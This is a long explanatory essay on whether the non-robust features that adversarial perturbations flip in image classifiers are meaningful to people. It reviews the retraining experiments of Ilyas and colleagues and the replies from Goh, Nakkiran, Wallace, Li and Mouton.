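# Do Features That Small Perturbations Can Flip Mean Anything to People?

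## Sensitive, recognisable and used: three separate properties of a feature

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "frog" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Engineers tune a network's settings by running it on many labelled pictures and correcting its mistakes. Researchers have known since 2013 that someone with access to such a network can change the pixels of a frog photograph by amounts too small to notice and make the network label it "truck". The small change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the changed picture is called an adversarial example.

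Many early explanations treated this weakness as an aberration, a side effect of working with thousands of pixels at once or of accidents in the training pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued instead that ordinary pictures contain patterns that really do predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse, and that a network trained only for accuracy uses these patterns along with all the others. They called them non-robust features and described them as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". As part of their evidence, they trained networks on pictures whose labels matched only the perturbations, and the networks still learned to classify ordinary pictures. In *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, Kim, Lee and Ro (2022) sorted a network's internal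 units by how much noise each tolerates. They reported that even the fragile units carry "human-perceptible semantic information", and said that this contradicted the 2019 paper.

The 2019 description is still in use. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, describe such features as predictive patterns that people cannot interpret and that small perturbations easily disturb, and *Natural Jammers* (2026) calls them imperceptible to humans. The "thus" in the original phrase presents incomprehensibility as a consequence of brittleness, but "brittle" describes how a small change affects a number inside a computation, while "incomprehensible" describes whether people can understand the feature. Neither word establishes whether the network's answer depends on the feature.

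### From pixels to a class

A picture enters a network as a list of numbers. A colour picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high has 3,072 of them, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The numbers pass through a series of layers made of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the total, such as turning negative totals into zero. The result is the unit's activation, and one layer's activations are the next layer's input. In a convolutional network, a common design for pictures, a group of units called a channel repeats the same small calculation at every position, so a channel that responds to a slanted edge does so wherever the edge lies.

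Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, call the last layer before the answer the representation layer. A linear classifier then turns its activations into a class by adding them up with one more set of weights. For two classes, labelled +1 and −1, Ilyas and colleagues write this last step as

C(x) = sign( b + Σ w_f · f(x) )

where x is the picture, f(x) is one activation, w_f is the weight on that activation and b is a constant. A positive total gives class +1. Each activation therefore works as a piece of evidence for or against a class, and its weight fixes how much the evidence counts.

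Training sets a model's weights to lower its average loss over the training pictures. The loss is a number that is high for a wrong answer and low for a right one. In the simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider, a feature helps only through its correlation with the label, so it makes no difference whether people can see the feature or whether it is easy to disturb.

### Finding a perturbation and training against it

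An attacker must first decide how large a change still counts as small. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) calls the changes within this limit the set of allowed perturbations. Under an L∞ limit, no pixel value may change by more than ε, though all of them may change at once. Under an L2 limit, the square root of the summed squared changes must stay within ε, so the attacker may concentrate the change in a few pixels. On the common pixel scale of 0 to 255, Mądry and colleagues used an L∞ limit of 8 for small colour photographs, and Mouton and colleagues used 4 for medical images. These limits are convenient stand-ins for "looks the same to a person", and nobody derived them from measurements of human sight.

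The search for a perturbation uses the same calculus as training. Training computes how the loss would change if each weight moved a little. An attacker computes how the loss would change if each pixel moved a little, which gives the gradient with respect to the picture. Projected gradient descent, the standard method, starts from a random point within the limit and nudges every pixel by a fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss. It then pulls any pixel that has strayed too far back to the edge of the permitted range, and repeats. In symbols,

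xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size, L is the loss, θ stands for the network's weights, y is the correct label and Π is the pull back into range. On the small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues trained against seven steps of size 2. Seven such steps could carry a pixel 14 levels from its starting value, well beyond the limit of 8, so the pull back matters. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the true one; this is a targeted attack.

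The method follows the local slope and does not prove that it has found the most damaging perturbation. Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated, much more damaging perturbations could exist. A successful attack therefore proves that a network is vulnerable, but a failed attack is weaker evidence that it is safe.

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. For each batch of pictures, the procedure runs the attack against the network's current weights and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures, keeping the original labels:

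min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the perturbation and E is the average over the data. This training produces a robust network, as opposed to a standard network trained on ordinary pictures. "Robust" always means robust to the kind and size of perturbation used in training, and only to a degree.

### The definitions of Ilyas and colleagues

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature very broadly, as any function that takes a picture and returns a real number. "How furry is this picture?" would be one, given some way to compute it. They scale each feature so that over the data its average is zero and its average square is one. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

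E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

The product y · f(x) is positive whenever the feature's sign agrees with the label, and for a useful feature its average is positive. The scaling keeps this average from exceeding 1. If the average is negative, flipping the feature's sign makes the feature useful.

A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Δ(x) is the set of allowed perturbations of picture x, and "inf" is the lowest value any of them can produce. The "inf" is inside the average, so the attacker may choose a different perturbation for each picture. A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second condition for every γ ≥ 0. Its worst-case average is therefore negative, so under attack it points to the wrong class on average.

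Suppose a feature has a usefulness of 0.6, meaning that y · f(x) averages 0.6. If an attacker can lower y · f(x) by at most 0.2 on any picture, the average stays at 0.4 or above and the feature is robust. If the attacker can lower it by 0.9 on every picture, the average falls to −0.3 and the feature is non-robust. Shrinking the permitted perturbation could make the same feature robust again, because robustness depends on both the feature and the size of the perturbation allowed.

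These formulas don't include a human observer, so the claim that a feature is "incomprehensible to humans" needs separate evidence. They also don't include the weight w_f, so they don't show whether a given network uses the feature, meaning that the feature affects its output. Usefulness depends only on how the feature relates to the labels, so a feature can be useful on a dataset even if the network never computes it, or computes it but gives it no influence on the answer.

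Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definitions do not quite match the intuitive idea. The sum of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can formally count as useful and non-robust, although all its predictive value comes from the robust part. They hold that their experiments rule out this explanation of their own results, but such a sum still fits the definition. They also allow that some adversarial examples may not work through useful features, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples that make no direct use of non-robust features "adversarial bugs". A flipped answer is therefore not enough to show that a perturbation flipped a feature with predictive value.

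### Four things called a feature

Under the broad definition, a feature is a function, but experiments need something more concrete. Ilyas and colleagues use the activations in a deep network's representation layer, and Springer and colleagues also call each unit of that layer a feature. Kim and colleagues use the channels of the last convolutional layer. In these experiments, a feature is a unit, meaning a part of the network that a researcher can read out or switch off.

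Research on the inner workings of networks often uses a third meaning, in which a feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations. If a layer has 500 units, its activations are 500 numbers, which together specify a point in a 500-dimensional space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines features this way. A single unit corresponds to a direction along one axis, but other features may lie across many axes. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) distinguishes a pattern in the input, the direction that encodes it, and the number that measures how strongly the pattern is present.

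In the fourth meaning, a feature is something visible in the image. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) look for shapes such as a car's tyre or a cock's crest in the perturbation itself. Springer and colleagues reserve the word "pattern" for what is visible in the image. They define a feature as a way a classifier measures an image, and a pattern as a set of images, such as all those that contain a stop sign.

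A finding about one of these objects need not hold for another. A unit may respond to several unrelated things, so that a picture of what excites it is muddled even though each direction involving that unit is easy to recognise. Conversely, every unit in a layer might respond to something people can name, while the function a network builds from hundreds of them does not. Ilyas and colleagues drew their conclusion from what a second network learned on relabelled pictures, and Kim and colleagues drew theirs from images computed to excite chosen units. Some of the disagreement may arise because they studied different objects.

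Some definitions also settle in advance whether features mean anything to people. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses "feature" for any representation in a model that corresponds to a concept people can interpret, so by definition no feature can be incomprehensible. Elhage and colleagues considered a similar definition but were wary of it, since a network might discover some structure in chemistry that nobody yet understands. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, define a feature purely by geometry and treat its meaning to people as a separate question to investigate. The dispute over non-robust features can be tested only under a neutral definition like this one.

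### The three properties

A feature is sensitive if a permitted perturbation can destroy or reverse its correlation with the label. It is recognisable if people can name what it responds to with better-than-chance accuracy. It is used if changing it changes the network's output, and its decision relevance is how much the output changes.

Some invented cases show that a feature can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a network separates cats from dogs, and an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255. Most of the cat pictures came from one camera, which left a faint grain 3 levels high, and the network gives this grain a large weight. The attacker can remove the grain from a cat picture or add it to a dog picture, and a person who sees it enlarged sees only static. This feature is sensitive, unrecognisable and used, like those in the 2019 account.

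Suppose another unit responds to whiskers that are 6 levels brighter than the fur behind them. The attacker can erase these as easily as the grain, but anyone can recognise them with the contrast turned up. The whisker feature is therefore sensitive and recognisable whatever the unit's weight. With a large weight it is also used, but with a weight of zero the network's answer does not depend on it. An image computed to excite the whisker unit would look the same in both cases.

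Robust features also vary in whether people can recognise them. The outline of a pointed ear, 100 levels darker than the background, survives the attack and is easy to name. But suppose the average brightness of 2,000 pixels scattered across the picture is 40 levels lower for cats. An attacker who moves every pixel by 8 can shift this average by no more than 8, so the feature is robust, but nobody shown those pixels would say "cat".

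If a change that flips a feature really is invisible, then two pictures that look identical to a person can give the feature opposite values, so nobody can read its value off the picture by eye. It doesn't follow that people can't name what the feature responds to once someone has isolated and enlarged it. Mouton and colleagues treat the lack of recognisability as a side effect of brittleness, which is a reasonable conjecture about typical features but isn't part of the formal definition.

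### What each property needs as a test

To test sensitivity, a researcher has to attack the feature within a stated limit and then measure its correlation with the label. The result can depend on whether the attack targets the feature or the whole network. Ilyas and colleagues use the perturbation that hurts the feature most, which is the "inf" in their definition. Mouton and colleagues instead define robustness by the perturbation that most raises the whole network's loss. A fragile feature could survive that attack because fooling the network did not require changing it.

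Kim and colleagues add random noise to the units themselves rather than to the image, and estimate how much each unit can take without changing the prediction. A unit that tolerates a lot of this noise might still change greatly when an attacker alters the image. The measurement also depends on how strongly the later layers draw on the unit, so it mixes sensitivity with use.

To test whether a feature is recognisable, people have to label it without knowing the right answer, and their accuracy has to be compared with a known rate of chance. Menn and colleagues set up such a test. They showed participants perturbations, with the contrast rescaled for viewing, and asked them to pick the best label from 20 classes. The correct answer was the class of the picture from which each perturbation came, and guessing would succeed 5 per cent of the time. If a researcher who already knows the class sees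 a dog in a swirl of colour, the observation is worth following up, but they may see the dog only because they expect it. The display matters too, since a faint pattern can be invisible at its natural strength and obvious after rescaling.

Researchers have to intervene on a feature to show that the network uses it. Joshi and colleagues distinguish whether A goes along with B from whether changing A changes B. A unit's activation may track the label "cat" even if changing the unit wouldn't change the network's decision, because the network may rely on other units that track the label equally well. The usual intervention is ablation, in which the researcher sets a unit to zero or to its average value and observes the output. The effect is easy to calculate in the representation layer, where setting a unit to zero removes exactly w_f · f(x) from the total. For a unit in an earlier layer, the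 effect passes through later layers, so the researcher has to measure it.

Even then, the result covers only the change the researcher made and the pictures they tested it on. Joshi and colleagues point out that a change in output after an ablation does not show that the removed part is the only source of the behaviour. An unchanged output is also ambiguous. If two units both respond to whiskers, silencing just one may not change the answer, even though silencing both would.

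## Training on images whose labels match only the perturbation

Ilyas and colleagues tested features by changing the training pictures, whereas an ablation removes a feature from a finished network. They built training sets in which, as far as they could manage, only certain features matched the labels. They then trained new networks on these sets and tested them on ordinary pictures with correct labels. If such a network does well, it must have learned something from those features that also holds for ordinary pictures.

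The experiments used two collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes that include cats, frogs and trucks. Restricted ImageNet groups larger photographs from ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects. The main network design was ResNet-50, a convolutional network 50 layers deep.

### Rebuilding pictures from a network's activations

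The first training set was meant to keep only robust features. To make it, Ilyas and colleagues took a robust network and recorded its representation-layer activations for a training picture x, say a frog. They then picked another training picture at random, say a ship, and changed its pixels by gradient descent until the network's activations for it came close to those for the frog:

min over x_r of ‖ g(x_r) − g(x) ‖₂

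Here g(x) is the list of activations for the frog and x_r is the picture being constructed. The finished picture kept the label "frog". Because the starting picture was random, whatever remained of it was uncorrelated on average with the label. The method assumes that the descent changes only features that the robust network computes. Ilyas and colleagues could not enforce this because they had no access to the other features.

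As a control, they repeated the procedure with the activations of a standard network. The pictures in this "non-robust" set still looked mostly like the random starting picture, so a picture labelled "frog" might look like a ship. They then trained a new network on each set in the ordinary way, without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 the accuracies were:

| Training pictures and method | Ordinary test pictures | Attacked, L2 limit 0.25 | Attacked, L2 limit 0.5 |
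|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, standard training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Original pictures, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from a robust network, standard training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from a standard network, standard training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

Changing only the training pictures gave a network some robustness, although much less than adversarial training did. The control network was about as accurate on ordinary pictures but had almost no robustness. Networks of other designs gave the same results, so the rebuilt pictures did not simply encode the weights of the network used to build them. When Ilyas and colleagues built the control pictures from random noise instead of photographs, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell to 45.60 per cent, perhaps because the training pictures no longer resembled photographs.

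Later tests found less robustness in the first set. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks, and measured 18.93 per cent accuracy at the L2 limit of 0.5 and about 12 per cent at an L∞ limit of 4 levels out of 255. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports 2.0 per cent at an L∞ limit of 8 levels, against 61.6 per cent for adversarial training. It also reports that the supposedly robust pictures still contained non-robust features.

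### Relabelling perturbed pictures

For their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues left the pictures almost unchanged and altered the labels:

1. They trained a standard network on ordinary pictures.
2. For each training picture, they chose a target class.
3. They ran a targeted attack of 100 steps towards that class.
4. They stored the perturbed picture with the target class as its label.
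5. They trained a new network, from random starting weights, on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary ones.

An image of a frog perturbed towards "truck" was labelled "truck" in the new training set. For CIFAR-10, the L2 limit on the perturbation was 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, a change of this size alters each by about 2.3 levels out of 255.

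The training set had two versions. In the random-target version, each image's target class was drawn uniformly from all the classes, so the visible content of an image gave no information about its label. In the fixed-target version, the target was always the class after the image's original class in the list, so every bird was labeled "cat" and every cat was labeled "deer". The visible content therefore predicted the training label perfectly, but a network that learned this rule would call every ordinary cat a deer.

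On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10 per cent, the new network reached 63.3 per cent after training on the random-target set and 43.7 per cent on the fixed-target set. The network trained on the original pictures reached 95.3 per cent. On Restricted ImageNet the figures were, in the same order, 87.9, 64.4 and 96.6 per cent. These are harder to compare with chance than the CIFAR-10 results, because 118 of the dataset's 203 ImageNet categories are kinds of dog. If the test pictures follow the same proportions, a program that always answered "dog" would score about 58 per cent. The relabelled sets do not favour that answer, though, because their targets are either uniform or shifted by one class.

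Ilyas and colleagues also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later. The networks scored 55 per cent when trained with random targets and 44 per cent when trained with fixed ones, so the result does not depend on peculiarities of the original test pictures.

### What the accuracies establish about the perturbations

The same team's *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains the result by contrasting two possible worlds. In the first, a network is vulnerable because it gives a large weight to some function of the pixels that is unrelated to the real classes. An attacker can change the network's answer by raising or lowering this function's value. A new network trained on the resulting pictures would learn to depend on the same function, and would then fail on ordinary pictures. In the second, the attacker flips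 features that help classify ordinary pictures, and a new network can learn those features from the perturbations.

The fixed-target result is strong evidence that the second world is at least partly true. The visible content of those pictures teaches a network the wrong answers, so the network could reach 43.7 per cent accuracy only if the perturbations carried information about real cats and frogs. Some features are therefore both useful and sensitive. The perturbations also changed the first network's answers, which means that network responds to something in them. But they altered many features at once, so the experiment does not measure how much any single feature affects the network's decisions.

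There is much less evidence about people. Ilyas and colleagues reason that small changes leave robust features in place and that people still recognise the original class, and conclude that the new labels look wrong to a human observer. That is very plausible for a frog labelled "truck", but they describe no experiment in which anyone judged the pictures. They also did not show anyone the perturbations alone, enlarged or otherwise, and ask what they contained.

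A viewer who misses the perturbation on an image of a frog might still recognize what the perturbation shows once it is enlarged, so calling "brittle" features "incomprehensible" is an inference. Engstrom and colleagues make the same inference when they describe the training data as meaningless to people, without testing it themselves.

### Robust features can leak into the random-target set

When the target labels are random, a robust feature starts out uncorrelated with them, but the attack can create a correlation. Engstrom and colleagues imagine a feature that is 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and an attacker who can shift it by at most 0.1. The feature is robust because the attacker can't reverse its sign. Random relabelling leaves half the cats labelled "dog" and half the dogs labelled "cat", so before the attack the average agreement between feature and label is zero.

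If the attack moves the feature by the full 0.1 towards each picture's new label, a cat with the target "dog" drops to 0.9, and a dog with the target "cat" rises to −0.9. The average agreement becomes 0.1. That can be enough for a network to learn which sign goes with which class. Because the sign separates cats from dogs perfectly on ordinary pictures, the network could score well on them without learning any non-robust feature.

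Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, looked for this effect in the real data. He took ten features from a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10. Each is a weighted sum of pixel values, so he could calculate exactly how far a perturbation could move it. He then trained a linear classifier on the relabelled pictures using only these ten features. On ordinary test pictures, it scored 23.5 per cent after training on the random-target set and 6.81 per cent after training on the fixed-target set. Guessing would score 10 per cent.

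Goh compares his figure of 23.5 per cent with a total accuracy of 88 per cent, but that total matches the Restricted ImageNet result, and the corresponding figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3 per cent. Leakage may therefore account for a larger share of the accuracy than his comparison suggests. He also calls his figure a weak lower bound, since a deep network could learn robust features that no weighted sum of pixels can express. However, he certified his features only against L2 changes of up to 0.25, half the limit used to build the dataset, and some of them might not be robust at the full limit.

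A result in the original paper's appendix fits the leakage explanation. Ilyas and colleagues built another random-target set by attacking a robust network, which relies much less on non-robust features. Training on this set gave 25.2 per cent accuracy, which they call poor. It is still well above chance, and faint traces of robust features would explain it.

In their reply to Goh, Engstrom and colleagues point to the fixed-target set, which they had designed partly with this problem in mind. In the invented example, every cat would be labelled "dog", and the attack could lower the feature only from 1 to 0.9. The average agreement would be −0.9, and a network that relied on the feature would get every ordinary cat wrong, so leakage could not raise the accuracy. Goh agrees that the fixed-target result is stronger evidence and finds it plausible that non-robust features produce most of the 43.7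 per cent.

Ilyas and colleagues also checked how often the fixed-target network followed the visible content instead. They scored its answers on ordinary pictures against the shifted labels, so that "deer" counted as correct for a cat. It scored 16.2 per cent on the shifted labels and 43.7 per cent on the true ones. When they built the fixed-target set by attacking a robust network, a network trained on that set scored 65.5 per cent on the shifted labels and 5.8 per cent on the true ones.

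The fixed-target set also addresses a loophole in the formal definition. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) points out that a feature can meet the definition even when its fragile part is useless. Engstrom and colleagues reply that an attack would flip only that part, so a network trained on the set would link the useful, robust part to the wrong class and fail on ordinary pictures.

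Leakage also affects the claim about people. Robust features include many that people recognise easily, such as the outline of an ear. The 63.3 per cent from random targets may therefore come partly from faint versions of patterns that anyone could name, so we can't conclude from it that a network learned only from patterns people find meaningless. The fixed-target set excludes only robust features, so a pattern that is easy to erase but easy to name once enlarged, like the faint whiskers described earlier, could still have contributed to the 43.7 per cent.

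### Perturbations with nothing useful to learn

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) asked whether every adversarial perturbation carries useful features. He reasoned that the usual attack tends to add them by default. Aeroplanes often appear against blue sky, so an attack that turns a dog into a "plane" may make the picture slightly bluer, and a new network can learn to associate that blue with planes.

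To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten extra networks that differed from the one under attack only in their random starting weights. He then searched for a perturbation that lowered

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where f is the network under attack, the fᵢ are the ten others, t is the target class and y is the correct class. The first term rewards changes that make f answer t. The second rewards changes that keep the other networks correct, so it discourages anything that would mislead networks in general.

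These perturbations fooled the attacked network almost every time, but they hardly ever transferred, meaning that they rarely made a newly trained network give the target class. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of perturbation:

| Attack | Transfers to a new network | Accuracy after retraining, true labels | Accuracy after retraining, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
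| Usual attack, L2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Usual attack, L∞ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L∞ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

With his perturbations, the retrained networks learned only to match the visible content to the wrong labels. So some adversarial perturbations exploit a quirk of one network, while others carry useful features. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they never claimed otherwise. Their argument requires only that some perturbations flip useful features, because fixing the quirks would not remove those perturbations.

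They also point out that Nakkiran's result agrees with one of their own. When they trained five network designs on the same fixed-target set, the original adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that learned more from it. Perturbations that never transfer and teach a new network nothing fit the same trend. Nakkiran's experiment also helps their case by showing that training on perturbed and relabelled pictures can fail, which makes the 43.7 per cent more informative.

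The table also limits Engstrom and colleagues' claim that networks trained on the fixed-target set follow the non-robust features more than the robust ones. This was true in their own experiment, where the network scored 43.7 per cent on the true labels and 16.2 per cent on the shifted ones. In Nakkiran's replication with the usual L∞ attack, the preference was reversed, with 23.7 per cent on the true labels and 40.4 per cent on the shifted ones. The preference depends on the attack and the training setup, although 23.7 per cent is still far more than a network could score by following the visible content.

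*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* replicated the random-target and fixed-target results in 2026, as well as Nakkiran's negative result. It also applied small random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to ordinary adversarial examples and to ones that don't transfer between networks. The ordinary examples kept their target label 95.1 per cent of the time. The non-transferring ones went back to their original label 85.7 per cent of the time, so most of them worked only with nearly exact pixel values. With a standard network, many of the very small perturbations were non-transferring, while larger ones mostly changed features shared across networks.

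Nakkiran describes the usual attack as a mixture of one component that carries features of the target class and another that is effectively random. This makes perturbations harder to judge by eye, because someone who sees only static may be looking at a recognisable pattern hidden by the quirks of one network.

Nakkiran also showed that a network can become fragile when the data contain no fragile pattern to learn. His pictures were entirely black or entirely white, apart from a little pixel noise, and one label in ten was wrong. A simple classifier for this task can withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.9. He trained a deep network on 10,000 such pictures until it fitted almost every label, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then flipped nearly all its test answers. When he stopped training after a single pass through the data, the network was robust.

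He also considers the formal definition of a non-robust feature empty. For any robust feature, one can define another function that gives the same values on real pictures and different values on perturbed ones, so every dataset contains non-robust features by definition. The objection is fair, so the 2019 argument depends mainly on the training experiments, which show that networks learn such features in practice.

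### Learning from mislabelled pictures without any perturbation

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, obtained a similar effect with unaltered pictures. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, and it reached 63.1 per cent accuracy on the test set. He then ran it on all 50,000 training pictures, kept the 18,768 it got wrong, and labelled each with the network's wrong answer. A new network trained only on these mislabelled pictures reached 49.7 per cent accuracy on the ordinary test set.

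In another test, Wallace trained a network to classify handwritten digits and then ran it on pictures of clothing. He labelled each garment with the digit the network predicted, so a dress might be labelled "8". A second network, trained only on the clothing with these labels, classified real digits with 91.04 per cent accuracy.

Wallace explains these results as model distillation, in which a new network learns what another has learned by training on its outputs. The wrong labels come from a trained network, so they carry information about how that network classifies images. On his account, training on the relabelled, perturbed images of Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of distillation, which does not require perturbations.

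Engstrom and colleagues reply that the new network can have a different design from the first, so it cannot be copying weights. It must be learning features from the first network, and it would do badly on ordinary pictures if those features were useless there. Engstrom and colleagues also cite Nakkiran's perturbed pictures, whose labels match the first network's answers too. A new network trained on those pictures learns nothing that helps on ordinary ones, so labels that match a trained network's answers are not enough for a new network to do well on them.

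This is a good defence of the claim that the features are useful, but Wallace's experiment makes it harder to claim that they mean nothing to people. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that a half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse in a field "frog". A new network trained on such labels would learn the same association and get some frogs right. If learning works this way, a network can learn from labels that all look wrong by using patterns that people easily see and name, such as a green background. That the labels in the 2019 experiment look wrong is therefore not evidence that the features behind them are incomprehensible.

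### A stricter test of usefulness

Li and colleagues argue that predicting labels in ordinary training is not enough to make a feature useful. A network can learn to associate a label with any consistent mark added to the pictures, however meaningless. They propose that a useful feature should help under several kinds of training, including self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from pictures without labels.

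Li and colleagues compared four training methods. The first was ordinary training with labels, and the other three were self-supervised. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar activations to altered copies of the same picture. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in missing patches, and in diffusion training, it learns to remove added noise. After each kind of self-supervised training, the researchers froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its activations. They divided each method's accuracy by the accuracy it reached with the original pictures, and used the lowest of the four ratios as the final score.

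For this comparison, Li and colleagues used the sets rebuilt from a network's activations, not the relabelled perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the robust set scored 0.791 and the non-robust set 0.307. Under ordinary training alone, the two sets are nearly equal, at 0.854 and 0.823 in figures they took from the 2019 experiments. The non-robust set also did much worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has small pictures in 200 classes. Its published score is 0.134, but the same row lists a ratio of 0.074 for contrastive learning, so at least one of the two must be wrong.

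Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training and do not capture the essence of the pictures. But the low scores may also reflect how faint the useful pattern is. In the non-robust set, most of what is visible comes from a random starting picture unrelated to the label. Training without labels does little to make a network preserve a faint pattern when it can represent the prominent content instead. The linear classifier, which learns from the same set, then gets almost no information about the label from the network.

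Their other experiments give the shortcut reading some support. They extracted non-robust features from networks trained with each self-supervised method and found that these, too, worked best under the method they came from. Features from a contrastive network gave 60.02 per cent accuracy under contrastive learning and 18.71 per cent under ordinary training. Adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained with labels but poorly between kinds of training. The separation between kinds of training is not absolute, however, since the contrastive attack's effect on classification grew as Li and colleagues simplified the attack step by step.

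The stricter definition does not overturn the 2019 result, because Ilyas and colleagues claimed only that the features correlate with the label and that a network trained on labels can learn them. It does change how much "useful" implies, since a feature may predict the label very well in one setting and be nearly worthless for other purposes. The stricter definition does not involve a human observer either. Li and colleagues call the non-robust pictures noise-like and meaningless to people, but they base this on how sample pictures look, not on a test with participants.

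### The same experiment on medical images

Mouton and colleagues repeated the random-target experiment on medical pictures in 2026. They used five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical pictures, and shrank every picture to 32 pixels square. For each dataset, they trained a standard network, kept the training pictures it classified correctly, and perturbed each one towards a randomly chosen class. They then trained a new network on these perturbed pictures. Because the classes differ in size, they report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each class.

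On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, the new network reached 59.24 per cent accuracy, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays with two classes, it reached 81.62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The networks also beat chance on the other three datasets. Mouton and colleagues infer that these networks relied only on non-robust features.

That inference is stronger than the design allows, because the targets were random and robust features may have leaked into the perturbations. Mouton and colleagues did not run the fixed-target version, even on PneumoniaMNIST. That dataset has only two classes, so always choosing a target that differed from the true class would have fixed the targets by swapping every label. But they say that the new labels are uncorrelated with the robust features, which requires some pictures to keep their original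 class. The experiment shows that the perturbations contain information that generalises to unaltered medical pictures, but not how much of that information is non-robust.

They also tested the networks on pictures with changed contrast, blur, noise and other common defects. On PathMNIST, these defects cut the standard network's accuracy from 88.55 to 24.89 per cent. An adversarially trained network started lower but fell less, from 76.08 to 45.78 per cent. The networks trained only on relabelled perturbations mostly fell to just above chance, except on PneumoniaMNIST. Much of what these networks had learned therefore failed under common defects as well as under deliberate attack.

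Mouton and colleagues write that the relabelled pictures would look unchanged but mislabelled to a trained radiologist or specialist. They don't report showing the pictures or the perturbations to any clinician. A specialist might well notice things in an enlarged perturbation of a tissue slide that a lay viewer would miss, so the choice of observer matters more here than for frogs and trucks. For future work, Mouton and colleagues suggest asking clinicians whether they would prefer a more accurate model or one that is easier to interpret, which would not test whether clinicians can recognise the patterns a model has learned.

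## Non-robust features simple enough to write out

The retraining experiments show that perturbations carry useful information, but none of them isolates a single non-robust feature for inspection. Goh did so by studying linear features instead of deep networks. A linear feature is a weighted sum of pixel values. It can also be useful and non-robust, and its worst perturbation has an exact formula. Goh used this formula to compare two ways of building such a feature. Both kinds of feature fit the 2019 definition, but the attacker exploits something different in each.

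### What an attack costs a weighted sum

Let a be the list of weights, one for each pixel value, and subtract the average picture from every picture so that each pixel value averages zero. The weighted sum is written aᵀx. Goh divides it by its own standard deviation, which gives the feature the average square of one that the definition requires:

f(x) = aᵀx / ‖a‖_Σ, where ‖a‖_Σ = √(aᵀΣa) and Σ = E[xxᵀ]

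The table Σ records how much each pixel varies and how pixels vary together, so ‖a‖_Σ measures how much the weighted sum varies over real pictures.

Because f is linear, f(x + δ) equals f(x) + f(δ), and a given perturbation adds the same amount to the feature whatever the picture. The robust usefulness therefore splits in two:

E[ inf y · f(x + δ) ] = E[ y · f(x) ] + E[ inf y · aᵀδ ] / ‖a‖_Σ

An attacker who may add δ may also add −δ, so the sign of y makes no difference to the lowest value within reach. Under a limit of size ε, that value is −ε‖a‖_*, where ‖a‖_* is called the dual norm of a. For an L2 limit, it is the square root of the summed squared weights. For an L∞ limit, it is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The result is

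robust usefulness = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖_* / ‖a‖_Σ

The first term is the feature's ordinary usefulness, and the second is how much the attack reduces it. The reduction is large when the feature's weights are large compared with the variation they pick up in real pictures. If pictures vary along some pattern with a standard deviation of 1, an L2 attack of size 0.1 reduces the feature's usefulness by 0.1. If the standard deviation is only 0.01, the same attack reduces it by 10.

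Ilyas and colleagues found a related condition in a theoretical model where each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points. They traced vulnerability to a mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance and the one natural to the data. For a fixed total variance, an attacker can cause the least extra loss when the data vary equally in every direction. Photographs are far from meeting this condition because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

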